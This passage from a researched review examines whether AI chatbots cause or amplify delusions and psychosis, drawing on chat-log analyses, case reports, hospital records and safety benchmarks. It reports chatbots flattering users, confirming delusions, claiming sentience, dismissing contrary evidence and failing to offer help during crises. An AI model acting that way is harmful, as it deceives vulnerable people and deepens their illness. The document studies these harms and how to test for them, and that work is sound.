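The figures for grand significance and restatement are probably too high, since human raters rejected most of the flagged examples they saw. The figures for praise and sentience are more reliable. Restatement is the closest category to literal reflection, because its definition excluded replies that added anything substantial. Even if that figure is accurate, only about a third of the chatbots' messages were restatements. Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, about half the chatbots' rate.

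Moore and colleagues also summarise each log, and several summaries describe material that came from the chatbot. One user came to believe in a way of seeing into the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly, and decided to notify space agencies. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it produced love letters in a character's voice. A third presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.

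Other cases are more mixed. A chatbot invented a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", but the user had asked for mind-blowing insights. One user pasted in long texts about machine consciousness, and another asked the chatbot to disregard reality. The chatbots also did a good deal of plain mirroring. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to imply or claim that it was sentient, which is a different idea from the one the user had just expressed. The study did not formally test who raised each idea first, so it doesn't show what proportion of the delusional material began with the chatbots.

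A later experiment avoids that difficulty by giving different models the same user messages. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users in the same collection and had other models write the next reply. The share of replies with delusional content ranged from 11% to 70% depending on the model. In one model, 100 extra messages of earlier conversation raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for delusional content in the chatbot's previous replies.

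So chatbots do add content. What a user writes strongly influences the reply, but many replies are still possible, and the company's choices help determine which one the user gets.

### Whether the replies changed what users believed

*The Dynamics of Delusion* addresses the harder question of influence on the user. Largely the same team analysed essentially the same logs, 390,447 messages from 19 people, so the paper offers a second analysis more than new evidence. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of further ones along four pathways: from user to chatbot (mirroring), from chatbot to user (reinforcement), from the chatbot to its own later messages (self-consistency), and from the user to their own later messages (entrenchment).

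For a user's message, the model has this form:

log-odds of a delusion = a + b₁ × (influence of the chatbot's delusional messages) + b₂ × (influence of the user's own delusional messages)

A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The constant *a* is the user's starting level. Each delusional message adds to the relevant influence, which then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence builds up. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

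Mehta and colleagues first compared this model with one that assumed, as the reflection claim does, that the chatbot has no influence on the user. The reduced model fitted much worse. The test statistic for the difference was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would be significant. With so many messages, even a small effect would be significant, so the sizes of the effects matter more. The table converts the published estimates into multipliers on the odds of a delusional message.

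| Pathway | Next message | One message later | Two messages later | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (mirroring) | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| Chatbot to user (reinforcement) | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot to itself (self-consistency) | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 | 2.97 |
| User to self (entrenchment) | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.48 |

The first three columns show the effect of a single delusional message. For a typical participant, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from about 7% to 21%, but the effect nearly disappears within two replies. A delusional reply from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%, and this effect fades more slowly. The last column adds up the remaining effects of all earlier messages at an average moment. By this measure,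 the chatbot influences the user slightly more than the reverse, partly because the chatbots produced more than twice as many delusional messages as the users.

Self-consistency has the largest figure in that column. In these logs, a chatbot's own earlier messages did more than the user's to keep it on a delusional course, although public discussion of these cases is mostly about flattery. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. They suggest that developers test whether a model can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

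These findings rest on the order of events, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one thing can help to predict another without causing it. If Ruth's mania were building over several weeks for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, her messages and its replies would become stranger together. Errors in the labels could also create a false effect. The labelling model missed about one in five of the users' delusional messages. Suppose it misses one of Ruth's, the chatbot agrees with it, and she then repeats herself. The data will show a delusional reply followed by a delusional message from her, although the reply changed nothing. Because the statistical model treats the labels as correct, some of the estimated reinforcement could come from cases like this. The labels also record what people typed, which may not match what they believed.

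Theory can help show whether an effect on belief is plausible. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user with no psychological weakness. She is an ideal Bayesian, so she changes her confidence in a claim by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion based on her current confidence, and the chatbot has two pieces of evidence to draw on, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary.

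The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward either the true claim or the false one. Once reports for the false claim outnumber those for the true one by twelve, she is 99% confident in the false claim, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common even when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half the users ended up convinced of the falsehood. Earlier measurements had put the sycophancy of leading models at 50% to 70%.

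Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the spirals but did not stop them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still select which facts to report. When the user voices the false belief, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, but only a 40% chance that an impartial chatbot would report such evidence. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous than moderately sycophantic ones because the user could spot them, but moderate sycophancy still caused more spirals than impartiality. With both remedies in place, the risk still rose with sycophancy, perhaps because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

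The simulation assumes that users change their minds, so it cannot show that real users do. A real person can also learn from friends, newspapers and a bank balance, and being 99% sure of something false is not a psychotic illness. But the simulation does undermine the reflection claim's step from "it only gave back her own opinion" to "it had no effect". The sycophantic chatbot only agrees with whatever the simulated user last said, and it does damage because she counts her own opinion, repeated back to her, as new evidence.

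There is also some direct evidence from people. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made participants more certain of their beliefs, and others in which small errors of judgement grew as people and AI systems responded to one another. None of these experiments involved delusions, but they make it hard to defend the claim that chatbots' replies have no effect on ordinary opinions. The claim could still be true of delusions, but its defenders would have to explain why people losing touch with reality would be less open to encouragement than everyone else.

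### People who would have worsened anyway

The chat logs can't settle the most cautious claim, since they include no users who stayed well. But they show that many of these users had earlier troubles. In 15 of the 19 logs, the labelling model flagged at least five messages in which the user reported a mental disorder. The label also covered self-diagnoses, however, and human raters confirmed only six of the ten flagged messages they checked.

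*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection of reports and gives a different impression. People sent these 185 reports to the Human Line Project about themselves or someone close to them. About a third mentioned an earlier mental illness and 6% an earlier psychotic disorder, while 45% suggested that a new illness had appeared. The first two figures are probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about psychiatric diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned one. Of the 102 reports that described delusions, 49% also described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Nobody verified the accounts, and the people who sent them already believed that a chatbot had done harm.

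Better figures on psychiatric history would not settle the question, which depends on how the same people would have fared otherwise. A sudden change to a product can sometimes give a clue. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms that people could date began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that its updated model was excessively sycophantic, and it gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. The timing fits the idea that design matters, but it also fits growth in the number of users, as Morrin and colleagues say. Only 86 reports gave a date.

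The general claim that chatbots affect only people who would have worsened anyway is hard to reconcile with the idea of vulnerability it relies on. If illness begins at a threshold, some people are always just below it, and a modest push would make them ill. For the claim to be true, chatbots must never have given that push to anyone just below the threshold, despite having hundreds of millions of users. That would be a strange coincidence, and nobody has offered evidence for it.

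The claim may still be true of a particular person. Ruth might have had an equally severe episode that spring even if she had never opened the chatbot, and no one could rule that out from her chat log alone.

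## What case reports and patient records show

Ruth's chat log would contain everything she and the chatbot wrote, but not how she slept, what medication she took or what illnesses ran in her family. Psychiatrists who treat such patients can find these things out, so their case reports and hospital records are the best place to look for how often a chatbot starts an illness, how often it worsens one, and how often an ill person simply works the chatbot into existing delusions.

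### Two first episodes of psychosis

The most detailed case comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had been diagnosed with major depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a stimulant (methylphenidate). Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

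Ms. A began using GPT-4o after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. She asked it about mundane things, but also about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, and whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. Through another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

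The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. Her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She was hospitalized again, for three days.

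"New-onset" means only that Ms. A had no earlier psychosis. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, the stimulant, lost sleep and a self-described tendency to magical thinking as possible contributors. In the threshold formula, both V and S were already high when she opened the chatbot. Even so, they conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the delusions form, in a way that a television or radio could not.

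Her relapse complicates this conclusion. ChatGPT had by then moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions came back largely without its encouragement. If lost sleep and a stimulant were enough to cause the relapse, they may have been enough to cause the first episode too. But she was now off antipsychotics a few months after a first episode and already had a delusion to return to, so it may have taken less to trigger the relapse. Too much had changed between the two episodes for a comparison to show how much the chatbot contributed.

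*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a case that developed more slowly. A 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history began talking to a chatbot about her marriage, and over several months worked up to several hours a day, often late at night. At first she felt better. Then she noticed how closely the replies resembled what she wished her husband would say, and decided that he was secretly writing them. Her use began about a year before she came for treatment, so it is harder to explain as an early symptom than Ms. A's two nights of use. But she was also looking after a two-year-old who was often ill, facing a return to a demanding job and sleeping badly, and her mother had suffered from depression. She recovered with a combination of antipsychotics, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy, so it is impossible to say which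 of these helped.

### Chatbots in an illness already under way

In other cases the order of events is clear. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and he was spending his evenings alone with an AI system instead of gaming and using social media. The AI system cannot have started his illness, but it could have prolonged it.

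*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reaches a similar judgement. The psychiatrists counted the chatbot among several factors that affected how the patient behaved, engaged with treatment and deteriorated, but did not consider it the primary cause. A chatbot could plausibly amplify an illness in this way, because a patient whose delusions it confirms has less reason to take medication.

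### Searching hospital records

Psychiatrists write up cases they find unusual, so case reports cannot show how common each pattern is. Two groups have searched whole record systems instead.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, led one of the groups. It searched 10.7 million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in one Danish region. It looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated by ChatGPT, and found matches in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and agreed that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. The possible harms included delusions in 11 patients, suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients seemed to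 have used chatbots constructively, for instance for company or to learn about their illness.

Østergaard's group states that these notes are not evidence of causation, since nobody knows how the same patients would have done without a chatbot. The count of potentially harmful cases also mixes roles that matter for blame, because it includes both chatbots that stimulated a delusion and chatbots that a delusion happened to be about.

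Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did separate the roles. They searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026, and found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. According to the notes, chatbot use had made psychosis worse for 28 of them. Another 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, so AI can evidently become part of a delusion without any chatbot use.

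The researchers then classified the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, using the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They rated the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none. The remaining case fitted none of the roles. They may have found no coauthors because doctors' notes seldom record who contributed which idea, whereas the logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain many chatbot contributions.

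Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, yet there were only three catalysts, probably because a catalyst requires a previously healthy person. Twenty-four of the 28 had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one too. Many of these patients were presumably like Ms. A, new to psychosis but not to mental illness. Only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode, and Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots in the early phase of psychosis. The difference may also arise because psychiatrists ask new patients more about recent habits than they ask patients they have treated for years.

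Most of the harmful interactions (24 of 28) appear in notes written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

### Missing denominators

Risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed, and neither hospital system has data on how many of its patients use chatbots. The 38 Danish cases would be about 1 in 500 if 20,000 of the patients used chatbots, but about 1 in 50 if only 2,000 did. The count of 38 is also uncertain, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or a rival product.

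*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year. All of them faced charges for violent felonies, a very unusual group, so the proportion can't be used to estimate the risk to a typical user or even a typical patient.

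This problem is worst in news stories. A full comparison needs four groups: users who fell ill, users who stayed well, non-users who fell ill, and non-users who stayed well. Journalists writing about "AI psychosis" look for cases that involve both a breakdown and a chatbot, so the press covers only some of the users who fell ill, probably the most dramatic cases. Cases that become public through lawsuits are even more selected, because lawyers choose which claims to bring.

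### Estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania, also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of 800 million users. The estimate for users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT is also 0.15%. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

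OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to catch rare conversations will also flag innocent ones. Suppose that 500 people in a million really are psychotic or manic and the system catches 400 of them. If it wrongly flags just 300 of the other 999,500, it will report 700 people, or 0.07%, and more than two fifths of them will be false alarms. (Only the 0.07% is OpenAI's figure.)

Even a perfect count would not show whether the chatbot caused these emergencies. The figure could be 0.07% if the chatbot had caused all of them, caused none, or prevented an equal number of others. A comparison would need the rate among similar people who don't use a chatbot, measured in the same way, but the method relies on scanning chatbot conversations, which those people don't have. A rate below that of the general population would not show that the product is harmless either, because the system detects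 only what people choose to type.

Bergson and colleagues report a figure of 0.013% of patients over three years, while one of OpenAI's estimates is that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. These are different quantities, so their closeness means little, although Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's. The 38 Danish patients happen to be 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's weekly figure, but this match means equally little.

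The estimates do matter for blame in another way, because they mean OpenAI has known since October 2025 at the latest that very large numbers of people probably use ChatGPT while suicidal or losing touch with reality. The company can't call these users unforeseeable, whatever brought them to that point.

Anthropic's data bear more directly on who is most at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Augustin and colleagues cite, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using a language model to rate how vulnerable the users seemed. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The researchers also rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. If a chatbot confirmed a delusion, for example, the potential would be rated severe. Conversations with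 moderate or severe potential were more common among more vulnerable users. Within those conversations, more vulnerable users were also more likely to show signs of having adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted.

The pattern fits the idea that vulnerable people are easier to lead astray, but some of it may come from the method. A chatbot can confirm a delusion only if the user has expressed one, and someone who expresses a delusion is likely to be rated vulnerable. The rating also describes the user's state during one conversation, so it combines what the threshold formula calls V and S, and someone with a lifelong illness could get the same score as someone having a terrible week. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone was better or worse a month later.

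### When the illness drives the chatbot use

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. Sarma thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a similar early sign of illness, as Ruth's late nights may have been. This would be reverse causation, in which the illness leads to the chatbot use.

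Chatbots could appear to cause mania even if they were harmless, because mania leaves people talkative and awake at night, which can lead them to use chatbots heavily. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 people with bipolar disorder become manic in a given month, and that half of the manic people use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the others. Five of the 104 heavy users are then manic (4.8%), compared with five of the other 896 people (0.6%). Heavy users are more than eight times as likely to be manic, far above the relative risk of 2 that courts look for.

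Following people over time does not automatically solve the problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. People who were still heavily engaged at the end had lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured all three in the same final survey, so unhappy or isolated people may have kept using the chatbot more.

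Another approach is to match users with similar non-users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this for Reddit users who had taken up an AI companion, using their earlier posts about depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, among other things. Matching can account only for differences that were visible beforehand. If people tend to take up a companion just as their lives start to go wrong, the companion will still appear to have caused their later decline.

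Adjusting for distress can also hide a real effect. In a survey of 202 people with mental health concerns, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) adjusted for their distress over the past 30 days. That makes sense if distress shapes how people use chatbots. But if a chatbot had caused some of the distress, the adjustment would remove part of the harm the researchers were looking for.

### Experiments, and who takes part in them

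Random assignment removes reverse causation, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

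That result bears on vulnerability because isolation is part of a diathesis. If months of chatbot use leave someone lonelier, the product may be raising V as well as adding to S. But the evidence on loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot might relieve loneliness for an evening while replacing a phone call to a friend.

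Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. Neither comparison tested whether earlier illness made a difference. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellness app among students, did examine baseline mental health and found no significant difference in benefit after correcting for the number of comparisons. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a small pilot without a control group, the people with the worst symptoms improved most. Belsky and Pluess's theory of differential susceptibility would predict this for a supportive product, but people who join a study when they feel at their worst also tend to improve without any help.

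These experiments are much too small and short to detect psychosis. If 5% of participants were vulnerable and the invented risks in the worked example applied, we would expect about 0.02 episodes in total over two weeks among the 319 people in Zhao and colleagues' one-day group. Researchers would have to repeat the study about 50 times to expect one case. Trials that exclude high-risk people for their own safety would have to be larger still.

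### Telling a trigger from an amplifier

Researchers can also isolate the effect of a design choice by varying one feature of a chatbot at a time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, in which the models differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. A similar trial could recruit patients with bipolar disorder who already use chatbots and offer half of them a safer version, while the rest keep their usual one.

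Another option is to compare each person with themselves. Ruth's genes and psychiatric history are the same in March as in April, so they can't explain why she became ill in one month and not the other. To check for reverse causation, researchers would need to measure sleep, mood and chatbot use often enough to see which changed first. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends this kind of close monitoring for young people at high risk, and Sarma's group at UCSF is asking patients for their chat logs to compare with what it knows about their mental health.

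A sudden product change offers a different kind of evidence, because it affects many users on a date unrelated to their illnesses. The table lists what researchers should expect to see in each case.

| If heavy chatbot use is | Order of events in one person | After a company withdraws a harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| An early symptom | Sleep or mood changes, then use rises | Episodes are as frequent and as severe as before |
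| A trigger | Use rises while sleep and mood are still normal | New episodes become less frequent |
| A trigger only for episodes that were coming anyway | Use rises while sleep and mood are still normal | New episodes dip for a while, then return to the old rate |
| An amplifier | Symptoms come first, then worsen after heavy use | Episodes are as frequent as before but milder or shorter |

The withdrawal of GPT-4o could serve as such an experiment, though a messy one. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after a backlash, and announced that developers would lose access in February 2026. Losing the model also upset many people. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users describe grief and betrayal, and one mourns a "best AI friend". If the loss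 set off some episodes while the safer replacement prevented others, the total number of episodes might barely change. A good study would compare people who had relied on GPT-4o with similar users of a chatbot that did not change, and follow both groups long enough for the grief to subside.

As of the end of 2026, psychiatrists have documented existing illness getting worse much more often than healthy people becoming ill, and they have good reason to suspect that chatbots contributed to some of the worsening. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the reported cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis. Østergaard argues, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These positions are compatible, because a warning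 needs less evidence than a finding of cause. Ruth's psychiatrist could sensibly tell her to avoid the chatbot at night without knowing what made her ill in the spring.

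## How safety tests can measure harm to vulnerable users

Researchers can test a chatbot before any patient uses it by having another language model play the patient. Hospital records come too late to protect anyone from a new model, and researchers can't ethically assign patients with bipolar disorder to a chatbot they expect to make them worse. A simulated conversation can show how the chatbot responds to someone who writes as Ruth did, though it can't show what made her ill.

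A test on a typical sample of users would miss most of the harm, because few of them would resemble Ruth. A test built on the diathesis-stress model deliberately varies vulnerability by giving the same script to simulated users with different psychiatric profiles, including a healthy one, and running every combination on several chatbots. The conversations need to be long, since problems often build up over many messages. Testers should report the result for the worst-affected group as well as the mean.

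### The amplification measure

Amplification, in such a test, is the change in a simulated user's state with the tested chatbot minus the change in the comparison condition. The state can be anything testers are able to score at the start and the end, such as how firmly the user holds a false belief on a scale from 0 to 10. For a user with vulnerability v, a tested model m and a comparison condition c:

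A(v, m) = [end(v, m) − start(v)] − [end(v, c) − start(v)]

A positive value means that the user ended up worse than in the comparison condition, and a negative value means better.

Suppose a vulnerable simulated user starts at 4. After 30 turns (a turn is one message and its reply) the user reaches 8 with Model X, but falls to 3 with a safer chatbot. Model X's amplification is 4 − (−1) = 5. A sturdy user who starts at 1 ends at 1.5 with Model X and stays at 1 with the safer chatbot, so the amplification is only 0.5. Suppose also that a rival, Model Y, has an amplification of 0.8 for everybody. If 5% of users are vulnerable, the results are:

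| | Sturdy users | Vulnerable users | Mean | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.5 | 5 | 0.73 | 5 |
| Model Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Model X has the better mean, although it is about six times as harmful to vulnerable users.

The result also depends on the comparison condition. If the vulnerable user's belief would have risen from 4 to 6 without a chatbot, Model X's amplification is 2 instead of 5. But testers can't learn from a simulation how a real person would have fared alone, so they would be assuming the figure of 6. Comparing two chatbots doesn't require this assumption.

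If testers write every message in advance, the simulated user can't get better or worse, so the test can score only the chatbot's replies. A simulated user that reacts to the replies can change, but two conversations that begin identically soon diverge. The simulation in *Technological folie à deux* used reactive users with varying levels of baseline paranoia, who each talked to GPT-4o mini for ten turns. Most later tests score only the chatbot's replies, so they measure a likely cause of amplification rather than amplification itself.

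### Fixed scripts

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, an early benchmark of 16 scripted conversations, each 12 turns long and modelled on reported cases. In each conversation, the user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion, and then to a plan that could hurt someone. The researchers ran the scripts on eight models and used a ninth to score the replies.

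Delusion confirmation is scored from 0, for a reply that challenges the delusion, to 2, for one that agrees with it or elaborates on it. The average was 0.91, close to the score of 1 for a reply that continues without taking a position. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42, GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst, at 1.34. Claude Sonnet 4 also suggested that users seek help in an average of 4.6 of the six possible turns per script, compared with 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

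Half the scripts state the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and the other half present them as ordinary requests. Models did worse on the disguised versions, offering help in an average of 1.6 turns, compared with 2.9 in the open ones. All eight models did badly on a disguised script in which a user who wants to found a cult asks about "intentional communities" and finally requests a membership agreement under which members pool their assets.

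psychosis-bench varies the model but not the vulnerability, because every user in it becomes delusional. The scripts also continue regardless of the replies, so a response that might have stopped a real person has no effect on the next message.

### A matched comparison

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) added a control by running simulated conversations in two versions, one with a delusion and one without. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 simulated people, each with one of three kinds of delusion: belief that the AI is sentient or godlike, belief that the user has a spiritual mission, or emotional dependence on the AI. Both versions lasted 16 turns and opened identically. In both, distress rose in stages from none to a crisis involving self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to hurt others.

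The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models. Another model scored each reply using the psychosis-bench measures, plus four measures of empathy. The table shows the main results when the chatbots had only minimal instructions.

| Model | Replies that went along with a delusion | Offers of help when the user was delusional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | More frequent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | More frequent |
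| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | More frequent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53–61% | Less frequent |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53–61% | Fell from 66% to 22% of conversations in the crisis stage |
| Qwen3 30B | 53–61% | Fell from 37% to 11% of conversations in the crisis stage |

In the version without delusions, every model scored below 6% on the first measure, but that contrast means little because there was hardly anything delusional to go along with. The last column is better evidence because the user reached the same kind of crisis in both versions. OLMo and Qwen were much less likely to offer help to a user who described self-harm as part of a spiritual mission than to one who was simply in despair.

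The weaker models failed even though they could spot the distress. When asked to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 88% to 99% of delusional crisis turns, almost as often as in other crisis turns. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each delusional premise a chatbot accepts makes it harder for the chatbot to object later. In delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance went with fewer offers of help (a correlation of −0.44), while in the control conversations they went with slightly more.

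The simulated users grew more distressed on a preset schedule, whatever the chatbot replied, so the study can't show that any model made them worse. It also left out delusions of persecution, and its 16-turn conversations were short compared with the months of use in some real cases.

### Vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full design. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. A model played a user with each of the 30 combinations and talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. The model also tried to provoke failures, so the results describe how chatbots behave under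 pressure.

The researchers looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which replies that would support most people repeatedly reinforce the process behind a particular illness. For example, reassurance may comfort an anxious traveller but strengthen the compulsions of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Concerning replies were most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. They became more frequent as conversations went on, and increased fastest for those two conditions. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received significantly fewer. The results also show why testers should report scores for the group that fares worst. xAI's Grok models scored close to the other chatbots with obsessive-compulsive users, but far worse than any of them with manic users.

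In another experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. For at least five more turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than those in a continuation of the original conversation. This suggests that a single early correction can help, which fits the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues found in real logs.

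### What the companies report

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating in its mental health section, but not psychosis or mania. It gives results for the model alone, as software developers receive it, and for the claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions.

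| Suicide and self-harm tests of Fable 5.1 | Model alone | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to single risky messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Long conversations appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.45% |

One bad reply fails the whole conversation, so some drop is inevitable. But if each reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being safe, a ten-reply conversation would pass about 93% of the time. The fall to 60% suggests that long conversations are harder in themselves, which single-message tests can't detect. Reviewers at Anthropic found that the model sometimes described self-harm as a way to relieve difficult feelings, or agreed with users' fears about seeking help, even while urging them to get it. The company partly fixed the problem by changing the app's instructions before launch. Fable 5.2 has since replaced this version, according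 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable replies in the mental health test rose from 27% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 93% for the October version. The rise is probably due in part to how OpenAI built the test. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, and a test built from old models' failures tends to overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains, including in conversations where a risk of self-harm is apparent only when the messages are read together.

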